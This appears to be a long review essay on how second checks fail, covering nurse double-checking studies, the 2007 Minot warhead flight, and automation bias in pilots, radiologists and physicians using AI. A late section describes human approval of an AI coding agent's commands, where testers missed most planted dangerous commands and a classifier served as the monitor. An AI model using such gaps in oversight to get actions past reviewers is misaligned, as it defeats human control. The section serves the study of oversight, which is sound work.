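A checker who rarely finds errors can come to expect correct work without trusting anyone in particular. Like the factory inspectors in the THERP handbook, people who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Breast screening is one example, since only about 3 to 5 cases in 1,000 involve cancer. At some airports, software inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags so that screeners find something more often.

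Each check leaves fewer errors for the next checker to find. If a worker errs once in 100 tasks and the first checker misses 1 error in 10, the first checker meets an error every 100 tasks on average, and the second meets one every 1,000. This rarity alone could make the second checker miss a larger share of errors, even without knowing about the first check.

The effect can mislead an analyst who uses a test to measure a checker's basic error probability. If the test contains many planted errors, the checker will probably find a larger share of them than of the rare errors in ordinary work. The extra misses in ordinary work would then look like dependence on the worker, although the checker would miss just as many of a stranger's errors if they were equally rare.

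### Do workers become careless when they expect a check?

A second check may also change the first person's behaviour. Swain and Guttmann think that workers who know someone will check them rarely become careless enough to cancel the benefit. How careless that would be depends on the quality of the check. Suppose the worker makes k times as many errors as before, and the checker misses a fraction c of them. The check does more harm than good only if:

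k × c > 1

If the checker misses 1 error in 10, the worker would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit of the check. If the checker misses half, the worker's errors would only have to double. The supervisor in the THERP handbook has a 0.90 chance of missing a forgotten valve, so an increase of just over 11% in the worker's errors would be enough.

Experiments in which one person works after another mostly support Swain and Guttmann. In Cymek's blind experiment, first inspectors found an average of 4.5 targets in each quarter of the session, compared with 3.6 for people working alone. In the primed experiment, the figures were 4.4 and 3.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, but carelessness by first inspectors would have produced the opposite pattern. Cymek and Manzey also found no loss of effort by first inspectors in their chemical task, and Bertović's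 first inspectors did no worse when they expected a second inspection.

These participants were inspectors looking for flaws, not workers doing a job that someone else would inspect. Cymek's sessions lasted about an hour and paired strangers. Cymek notes that people may feel less observed at work than in a laboratory, and that their effort could drop more there. The results are evidence against an immediate drop in care, but they cannot rule out a habit of taking less care that develops over months with a trusted checker.

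The claim holds less well when two people share a task at the same time. In the 2016 monitoring experiment, each person failed to check 22% of trials when alone and 41% with a partner, so k was about 1.9. When one person failed to check a trial, the partner also failed to check it about a third of the time. This makes k × c about 0.6, so the pair still did better on average than one person alone. In the 2018 experiment without individual feedback, the loss of effort cancelled the whole benefit.

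Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan that assumes each additional person reduces individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, two or three people are more reliable than one, but a large enough crew is less reliable than a single person. None of these experiments tested a group of more than two.

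## How well do second checks work in hospitals and in weapons handling?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. UK law requires this for controlled drugs, which include opioids, and hospitals make their own rules for the rest. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required two checkers for injected chemotherapy, 85% for intravenous drugs, 83% for children's doses and 65% for intravenous fluids. The second nurse usually compares the drug with the prescription, recalculates the dose and confirms the patient's identity. With controlled drugs, the second nurse is also there to deter theft, so a hospital may have reason to keep the check even if it catches few errors.

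### Blind and primed checks on the ward

The rule is based on the assumption that two nurses who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. But a blind check easily becomes a primed one. If the first nurse hands over a syringe and says it holds 5 milligrams of morphine, the second nurse knows what to expect before looking. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. By that definition, a nurse who nods while a colleague reads out the label has not made a check.

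Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. Her main evidence comes from a Sydney children's hospital, where she and her colleagues followed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a blind check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the procedure step by step. Nurses made a blind check on 36 of them (1.0%) and a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%). They skipped or did not finish the check on the other 231 (6.5%).

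The observers counted a check as primed if the first nurse gave away even one detail, so some of the 3,296 primed checks may have been close to blind. But even a check that met the hospital's definition was not fully blind. Under hospital policy, nurses were not to share details, but the second nurse inspected a syringe that the first had already filled. If the second nurse read the volume in the syringe before calculating the dose, they had already seen the first nurse's answer.

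Managers can't tell from the signatures how a check was done. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, notes that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (2026) found that most of the English hospital policies it examined neither stress that the two nurses should work independently nor explain why.

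### Errors with and without a second nurse

In the Sydney study, a reviewer compared what each child received with the medical record, without knowing whether a second nurse had checked the dose. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from errors of timing. This broad definition helps to explain the high error rates:

| | Errors per 100 doses, second check | Errors per 100 doses, no complete second check | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
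|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a second check, after adjusting for 13 features of the patient, the nurse and the circumstances. A value below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with a second check. Where policy required the check, the researchers found no significant difference in the number or potential severity of errors.

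If the two groups of doses were otherwise alike, the second nurse's conditional error probability would be the errors left after two nurses divided by the errors left after one. For required checks this is 72/71, or about 1, which means complete dependence. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.65, the second nurse would have prevented an error in at most 35% of the doses that would otherwise have had one. A reliable checker under THERP's high dependence catches about half.

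However, the groups may not have been alike. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, and nurses may have skipped it when a dose looked simple. Some of those doses were partly checked, which would make the two groups more similar in how they were checked. The second nurse may never have examined some of the things the reviewer counted as errors. With only 36 blind checks, the study could not show whether blind checking works.

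Optional checks did better. Nurses chose to have 416 of 1,577 doses checked, and those doses had fewer errors, mainly because there were fewer wrong-dose errors (17 per 100, compared with 29). Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests that they asked when they were unsure. A colleague may pay more attention to a real question than to a request for a signature. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, so they might have made fewer errors on those doses anyway.

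Earlier studies do not settle how well double checks work in hospitals. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed research published up to October 2018. They found 13 studies and rated three as good. Only two of those three compared error rates with and without a double check, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. One of the two, a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, found that double-checking was associated with much lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44).

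Measured error rates depend heavily on how researchers count errors. A weaker study in the review, a 1992 trial on Australian geriatric wards, covered 129,234 doses and recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 under single checks and 2.12 under double checks, a reduction of about 29%. But the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and the error rate fell on every ward during the study. The observers in Sydney found more than 200 times as many errors per dose. The drugs and definitions differed, but staff clearly do not report most of the errors an observer would see.

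Another trial in the review, of insulin injections, counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports in the double-check group but from medical records in the single-check group. Koyama and colleagues point out that this favours double-checking, because people under-report their own errors. Even so, the apparent benefit was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for each nurse giving many injections.

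### Trials with planted errors

In a simulation, researchers know how many errors there are to find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient a drug that needed either one check or two. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. With a single check, 9% of the pairs noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong vial. With a double check, 33% noticed the wrong dose and 100% noticed the wrong vial.

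These results look better than independence would predict. If two nurses each independently missed the wrong vial 46% of the time, both would miss it 21% of the time, or in about four of the 21 pairs, but no pair missed it. The likely reason is that the double-check group gave insulin while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Koyama and colleagues note that nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate the degree of dependence. It did provide some direct evidence that a second person can do harm, because in a few pairs the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had raised a concern.

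Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran the first proper trial of blind checking, reported in *Is Independent Double-Checking Superior to Single-Checking*. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair used both single checks and blind double checks, in random order. The nurses had 640 chances to detect an error. They found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with blind double checks.

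One nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and two nurses missed 22.3%. Two independent nurses would have missed 11.4%. Dividing 0.223 by 0.337 gives a conditional error probability of 0.66, and with N at 0.337 the degree of dependence is 0.49, almost exactly THERP's high level. Given the confidence interval for the double-check result alone, the degree of dependence could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. The calculation assumes that each nurse in a pair would also miss 33.7% of the errors.

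That assumption is doubtful because of social loafing. Westbrook reports that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. If this applied to both members of a pair, each would have missed about 40% of errors, and the degree of dependence would fall to 0.25. About half of the apparent dependence would then come from reduced effort, and the rest could come from errors that were hard for everyone to see.

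The average also combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Experienced nurses missed 36.8% of errors with single checks and 17.5% with double checks, which gives a degree of dependence of 0.17, slightly above moderate. Nurses with less than five years' experience missed 27.0% with single checks and 33.0% with double checks. This difference was not significant, but dependence alone could not produce it, because even a completely dependent pair does as well as one nurse. A pair can do worse only if its members check less carefully than they would alone. The trial found this among early-career nurses, who detected 26% more errors when single-checking than when they were the first checker in a pair.

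The table compares these results with those from the wards. In the last column, N is each trial's own single-check miss rate where the trial measured one. For the geriatric wards, N is a guess based on the 33.7% measured in the 2026 trial.

| Setting | Errors left by two nurses, as a share of those left by one | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 trial, all nurses, blind | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 2026 trial, experienced nurses, blind | 0.48 | 0.17 |
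| 2026 trial, early-career nurses, blind | 1.22 | above complete |
| 2018 trial, wrong dose | 0.73 | below zero |
| 2018 trial, wrong vial | 0 | below zero |
| Geriatric wards, 1992 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Sydney wards, required checks, mostly primed | 1.01 | complete |

The results for nurses vary too widely for a single figure. Excluding the 2018 trial, because its drugs were mismatched, only the experienced nurses in the blind trial come near moderate dependence. The other groups are around high dependence or worse.

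### Steps that the check leaves out

A second nurse can catch an error only by checking the step that contains it. In an observational study of 2,000 doses at a UK children's hospital, staff followed the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time for 11 of its 15 steps, but only 30% of the time for the dose calculation. An analyst who assumed 90% compliance for every step would overestimate how often staff double-checked the dose calculation, where a second check is probably most useful.

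Simulations show the same gaps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 exercise in giving opioids safely, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Dosage was the item checked most often, by 48% of participants.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* applied human reliability analysis to emergencies in which time is short. The researchers identified 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could still have stopped, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step containing the error and did not notice it, and in the other 15 they did not check that step. Making the nurses check every step would therefore not have been enough. However, if the researchers counted only uncorrected mistakes as errors, the 100% miss rate partly reflects that definition.

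Checkers can catch many more errors when they are told what to look at. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites an experiment on wrong-patient drug errors. Second nurses with an ordinary checklist detected 15% of these errors, while those whose checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity detected 80%.

### The argument over the rule

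Supporters of double checks mostly defend a narrower rule than hospitals' current one. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, supports using blind checks selectively. ISMP Canada, which works on medication safety, expects them to work better on errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, than on those caused by a confusing label or a badly displayed decimal point.

PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, objects that both of the good studies that measured effectiveness favoured double-checking. Koyama and colleagues had counted the Douglass trial as showing no significant association. That trial found a clear benefit for wrong-vial errors but an uncertain one for wrong-dose errors, so each side can cite part of it. The 2026 trial strengthens the case for blind checks by experienced nurses, who left fewer than half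 as many errors with blind checks as with single checks.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, is weak evidence for double-checking all drugs. Compared with units that did so, units that double-checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year. But units with no second check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. If the checks were preventing the errors, the units without any should have done worst. The survey also relied on the units' own reports, and a unit that reports more errors may be better at noticing them.

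The main argument against the rule is the time it takes. Each check in the Sydney hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. That excludes the time spent finding a second nurse and the work that nurse had to interrupt. Westbrook argues that hospitals get almost no benefit from this time, and adds that nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly considered blind checks impractical on a busy ward. If those nurses are right, few patients will get the kind of check that produced the trial's better results.

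She also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the unit saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring about ordinary errors but is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the old rule had prevented one death in every 10,000 children, the unit would probably have seen no difference. Koyama and colleagues similarly note that their review could not measure how often a double check prevents a rare catastrophe.

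*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to make a single check the default for several months in six clinical services of the National Health Service in England. Nurses could still ask a colleague about a particular difficulty, such as a complex calculation, much as the Sydney nurses did when the second check was optional. The study will test whether a randomised trial is feasible. It has no control group and excludes cancer wards.

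### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, carrying six nuclear warheads that the crew did not know about. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after removing their warheads. Each flight carried 12 missiles on two pylons, the racks that hang under the wings. The only way to tell an armed missile from an unarmed one is to look through a small window in the missile.

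The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the first error to a change of plan. Munitions staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons originally chosen to be sent with another whose missiles had parts nearer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents. Those documents still listed the original pylon, which nobody had prepared, so its six missiles still had their warheads.

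Four groups should then have verified the payload before take-off. The table's description of what each group had to do comes from the Defense Science Board. Additional details come from *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a later assessment for the Air Force.

| Who | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, who open the storage building | Payload and safety status of every missile, before any other work | Did not properly verify the missiles or notice the warheads |
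| Convoy crew, who tow the missiles | Payload, before connecting the trailer | Skipped it, and connected the trailer while the first check was supposed to be under way |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Payload, before accepting the load | Signed for the missiles without checking |
| Aircrew | Payload and safety status of every missile on both pylons | The radar navigator looked at one missile, on the unarmed pylon |

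The accounts disagree about the crew chief. Spencer and colleagues write that no technical order required a check at that point, because everyone expected a non-nuclear load, and that the crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons. They also write that the loading crew should have confirmed the missiles' status, but that someone had removed this step from the loading checklist sometime in the previous ten years.

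Of the last three checks, only the navigator's was done at all, and though done only in part, it came close to working. Six of the 12 missiles were armed, so checking one at random would have had a 50% chance of revealing a warhead. Every missile on a pylon had the same kind of payload, so checking one on each pylon would certainly have revealed one.

Other safeguards also failed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident, includes a list of failures that an Air Force general accepted as "pretty accurate". The munitions scheduling office allowed the move without verifying the pylon's status. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number did not match the one due to be moved, but did not tell his supervisor or ask anyone to verify the payload. The aircraft commander did not confirm that the crew had checked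 each missile. Another general estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty.

After landing, the aircraft stood unguarded for nine hours. When the Barksdale convoy crew came to collect the missiles, they followed their checklist, looked through the window of each one and found the warheads. The Minot crews had omitted the same kind of check. The armed missiles were therefore not especially hard to recognise for someone who looked, unlike the errors that every inspector in a factory misses.

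The inquiries differed on whether this was a lapse by a few people. The Air Force blamed a breakdown of discipline in a small group at the two bases, but the Defense Science Board found that crews had been taking shortcuts for years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, and crews had got into the habit of doing other work during it. Some of the other crews the Board interviewed did not think that the instruction to "verify" a payload meant physically looking at it. The bomber force had also dropped a requirement for each group to check serial numbers and sign a document when it took custody of the weapons. This suggests a common practice, which would affect many moves in the same way.

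### One error and four checks

Suppose that staff send the wrong pylon once in 100 moves, and that each of the four groups would miss an armed missile once in 100 times. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones. The probability that the error occurs and gets past all four groups is then:

| Level | Chance that each check misses the error | Error passes all four checks | Roughly |
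|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | 1 in 10 billion |
| LD | 0.0595 | 0.00000013 | 1 in 8 million |
| MD | 0.151 | 0.0000053 | 1 in 190,000 |
| HD | 0.505 | 0.00065 | 1 in 1,500 |
| CD | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

An analyst who assumed the checks were independent would conclude that such a flight would almost never happen. Assuming high dependence makes the estimated probability 6.5 million times as high. The handbook's figures for routine checkers, which include no benefit from checkers after the second, give a similar probability of 0.0005.

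But high dependence still misdescribes what happened at Minot. Under high dependence, each group makes a real check about half the time, whatever the earlier groups did, so four groups stop about 93% of the errors. At Minot, the first group did not check properly, the next two did not check at all, and the fourth looked at the wrong pylon. The basic error probability of 0.01 applies to people who look through the window, so it has almost no bearing on the result.

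The analyst needs the probability that a group omits its check, and also has to ask whether the groups omit them together. If each of the four groups independently skipped its check 30% of the time, the THERP draft's figure for maintenance staff who ignore a written procedure, an error would get past them all about once in 11,000 moves. If instead all four skip the check on the same 30% of moves, because everyone believes the load is harmless, it gets past about once in 330. The general result is simple:

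probability of an undetected error ≈ 0.01 × s

Here s is the fraction of moves on which nobody checks. The risk equals the figure for high dependence when s is only 6.5%, and it is nearly eight times as high when s is 50%. Adding a fifth or sixth group makes almost no difference if it holds the same belief.

Complete dependence gives the right probability, 1 in 100, for a base where nobody ever checks. A further check can still be useful, however, since the first crew to follow the checklist found the warheads.

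The deputy maintenance chief doesn't fit on the scale. He noticed the discrepancy but told nobody, so the missiles still left the base. An analyst who counts only missed errors would record his check as a success, although recovery requires someone to correct the error as well as detect it.

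## Do people defer to the machines they check?

A machine can mislead the person who checks it in two ways. It can give wrong advice that the person follows, which researchers call an error of commission, or it can fail to flag a problem that the person then misses too, which is an error of omission. Both count here as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice.

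Errors of omission matter most when the machine is a safeguard. Suppose a filter scans a company's outgoing messages for passwords, and an employee also reviews the messages. A false alarm may delay a harmless message, but a password usually gets out because the filter didn't flag it and the employee missed it too.

### Students and pilots with an automated aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

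Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen.

The aid still improved overall performance, from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100. But it helped much less than it would have if the students' misses had been independent of the aid's. The aid left 6% of events unannounced, so if students had still missed only 3% of those, the two together would have missed about 0.2% of all events. They missed 2.4%, more than 13 times as many.

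The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt they could hand responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds, much as people do less when they share a task with a colleague.

Skitka's second experiment tested whether another person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a pilot operated the controls and a co-pilot helped watch for events. Across all conditions, participants missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error.

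If each person had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pairs would have missed only about 10%. A study of this size would very probably have detected such a large difference. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they were not checking full time.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the message alone would not have justified it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in such experiments also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator relying on the pilots'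 accounts could therefore conclude that they had checked.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines how often people fail when a machine has failed, using a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found no significant effect of the program on average accuracy, but it included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed.

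For their first study, Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had marked 10 cancers correctly, put marks in the wrong place on 11 and left 9 without any mark. Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's output. The researchers did not tell them that it would miss far more cancers than before. When the readers did unexpectedly badly, 19 others read the same cases without the output:

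| Cancers, by the program's output | Recalled by readers with the output | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the output missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Without those six, the miss rates for unmarked cancers were 67% and 46%, and the difference was still highly significant.

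Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something and then dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Readers in these studies were usually told to look at the films before the program's output, so this instruction may not be enough to prevent either problem.

The comparison has weaknesses. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two studies at random, because they planned the second only after seeing the results of the first. The second group also recalled more healthy women (14%, compared with 10%) and more of the correctly marked cancers, although neither difference was significant. Its readers may simply have been more willing to recall patients. But the gap between the groups was widest for unmarked cancers, which suggests that the missing marks had a separate effect.

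The same reassurance helped readers when the patient was healthy. They correctly cleared 94% of the unmarked healthy women with the program's output, compared with 88% without it. When a program marks too much, the absence of marks is informative, so it may be reasonable for readers to give it weight. But readers who do so are no longer checking independently for cancers the program missed.

Readers without the output also missed 54% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 10% of the correctly marked ones. They could not have deferred to marks they never saw, so the unmarked cancers were hard for both people and the program.

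### Radiologists given wrong ratings

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

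| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy is measured against cases where the suggestion was correct, which probably raised accuracy, so it overstates the harm relative to working alone. People are also easier to sway on a rating scale than on a question with one clear answer, because neighbouring categories can both seem reasonable.

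*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that more experienced readers were less influenced by an AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without the AI's findings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the findings to 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each group made only 30 such readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune. It also didn't test whether readers defer to the AI when it misses an aneurysm.

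### Physicians and language models

The earlier aids marked a picture or gave a short instruction. A language model's answer can also include supporting arguments and sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and links to the evidence. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

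On 48 occasions, a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. The physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%) and abandoned it 17 times. The citations seem to have mattered a good deal. Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support kept theirs in 23 of 25. This is only an association, because the physicians judged the citations themselves, and those already persuaded by the answer may have been readier to see support for it.

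The published counts also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Working alone, physicians were wrong in 44 of those 92 (48%), compared with 29% of all decisions. After seeing CORA's answer, they were wrong in 61 of the 92, an estimated conditional error probability of 66%. About half of the rise from 29% to 66% therefore came from questions that were hard for both the physicians and CORA, and about half came from deference.

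*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which training in the use of AI did not prevent physicians from deferring to a language model. One group received some erroneous recommendations from the model, and the control group received only error-free ones. Physicians in both groups could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the control group scored 84.9%, and the group exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower. This difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, because the control group had good advice.

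Pathology experts sometimes deferred to wrong AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which they judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong advice. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert who was right would give in to wrong advice must be higher than 7%. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

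### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that write software can run commands on a user's computer, including commands that delete files or send data elsewhere. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the user could approve or refuse each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

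Most of the commands are presumably safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't show how often people miss a dangerous one. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this kind of decline in attention "approval fatigue".

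An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published enough detail to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86% of all the dangerous commands and 95% of the 116 that the classifier missed. They caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of the classifier's. With so few catches, their true catch rate on these commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

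The testers approved requests without the classifier's help, so they were not deferring to it. The dependence must come from some commands that look harmless to both. Someone who knew that a classifier had already passed a command might look even less carefully, but Anthropic did not test this.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose from a bad command because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for a programmer who is protecting valuable files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

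### Training, explanations and accountability

Skitka's second experiment is the most direct test of training. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. With no instruction to verify, they had to remember to check for these events themselves.

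Warnings about a machine's errors can reduce over-reliance on it if they are strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments with simulated mammograms. In the first, telling participants about the drawbacks or benefits of the program made no difference. In the second, a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. The result was similar in the third, where targets were rarer.

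Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance on machine advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to the literature review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The results for CORA are consistent with this. A citation helps a physician who reads it critically, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing if it seems to support that answer.

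A safeguard that finds nothing wrong usually gives the reviewer no explanation to examine. Most of this research on explanations therefore has little bearing on problems the safeguard misses.

The evidence on accountability is divided too. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some airline pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But that comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their results.

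### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject good advice. When physicians in the CORA study were wrong and CORA was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice, and that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

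*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with either a language model or conventional resources alone. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so much of its potential help went unused. Distrust may explain only part of this, since the physicians had to prompt the model themselves and may have done it less well than the researchers.

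These findings are compatible with the evidence of deference, because a physician can reject correct advice on one case and accept wrong advice on the next. The average will hide both errors. Distrust adds another way for a safeguard to fail, in which a person overrides a correct alarm. The dependence scale describes what happens after the machine has missed a problem, so an analyst has to add the chance of an overridden alarm separately. Frequent false alarms make overrides more likely, because they are a common reason for people to stop using automation.

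### Military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both deference and distrust in a survey experiment on national security, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in which they could receive advice from a human or an AI decision aid. They report in the published version that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

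The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected people's choices. The participants were members of the public, so the results cannot be applied directly to trained operators, who work under pressure and follow rules of engagement. The pattern still suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase deference before further experience reduces it. Horowitz (2026) also thinks automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. However, he expects AI's effect on nuclear stability to depend mainly on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack.

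During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had wrongly classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the classification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use US Army and Navy air defence as a case study and warn that automation bias can weaken a user's ability to control an AI system.

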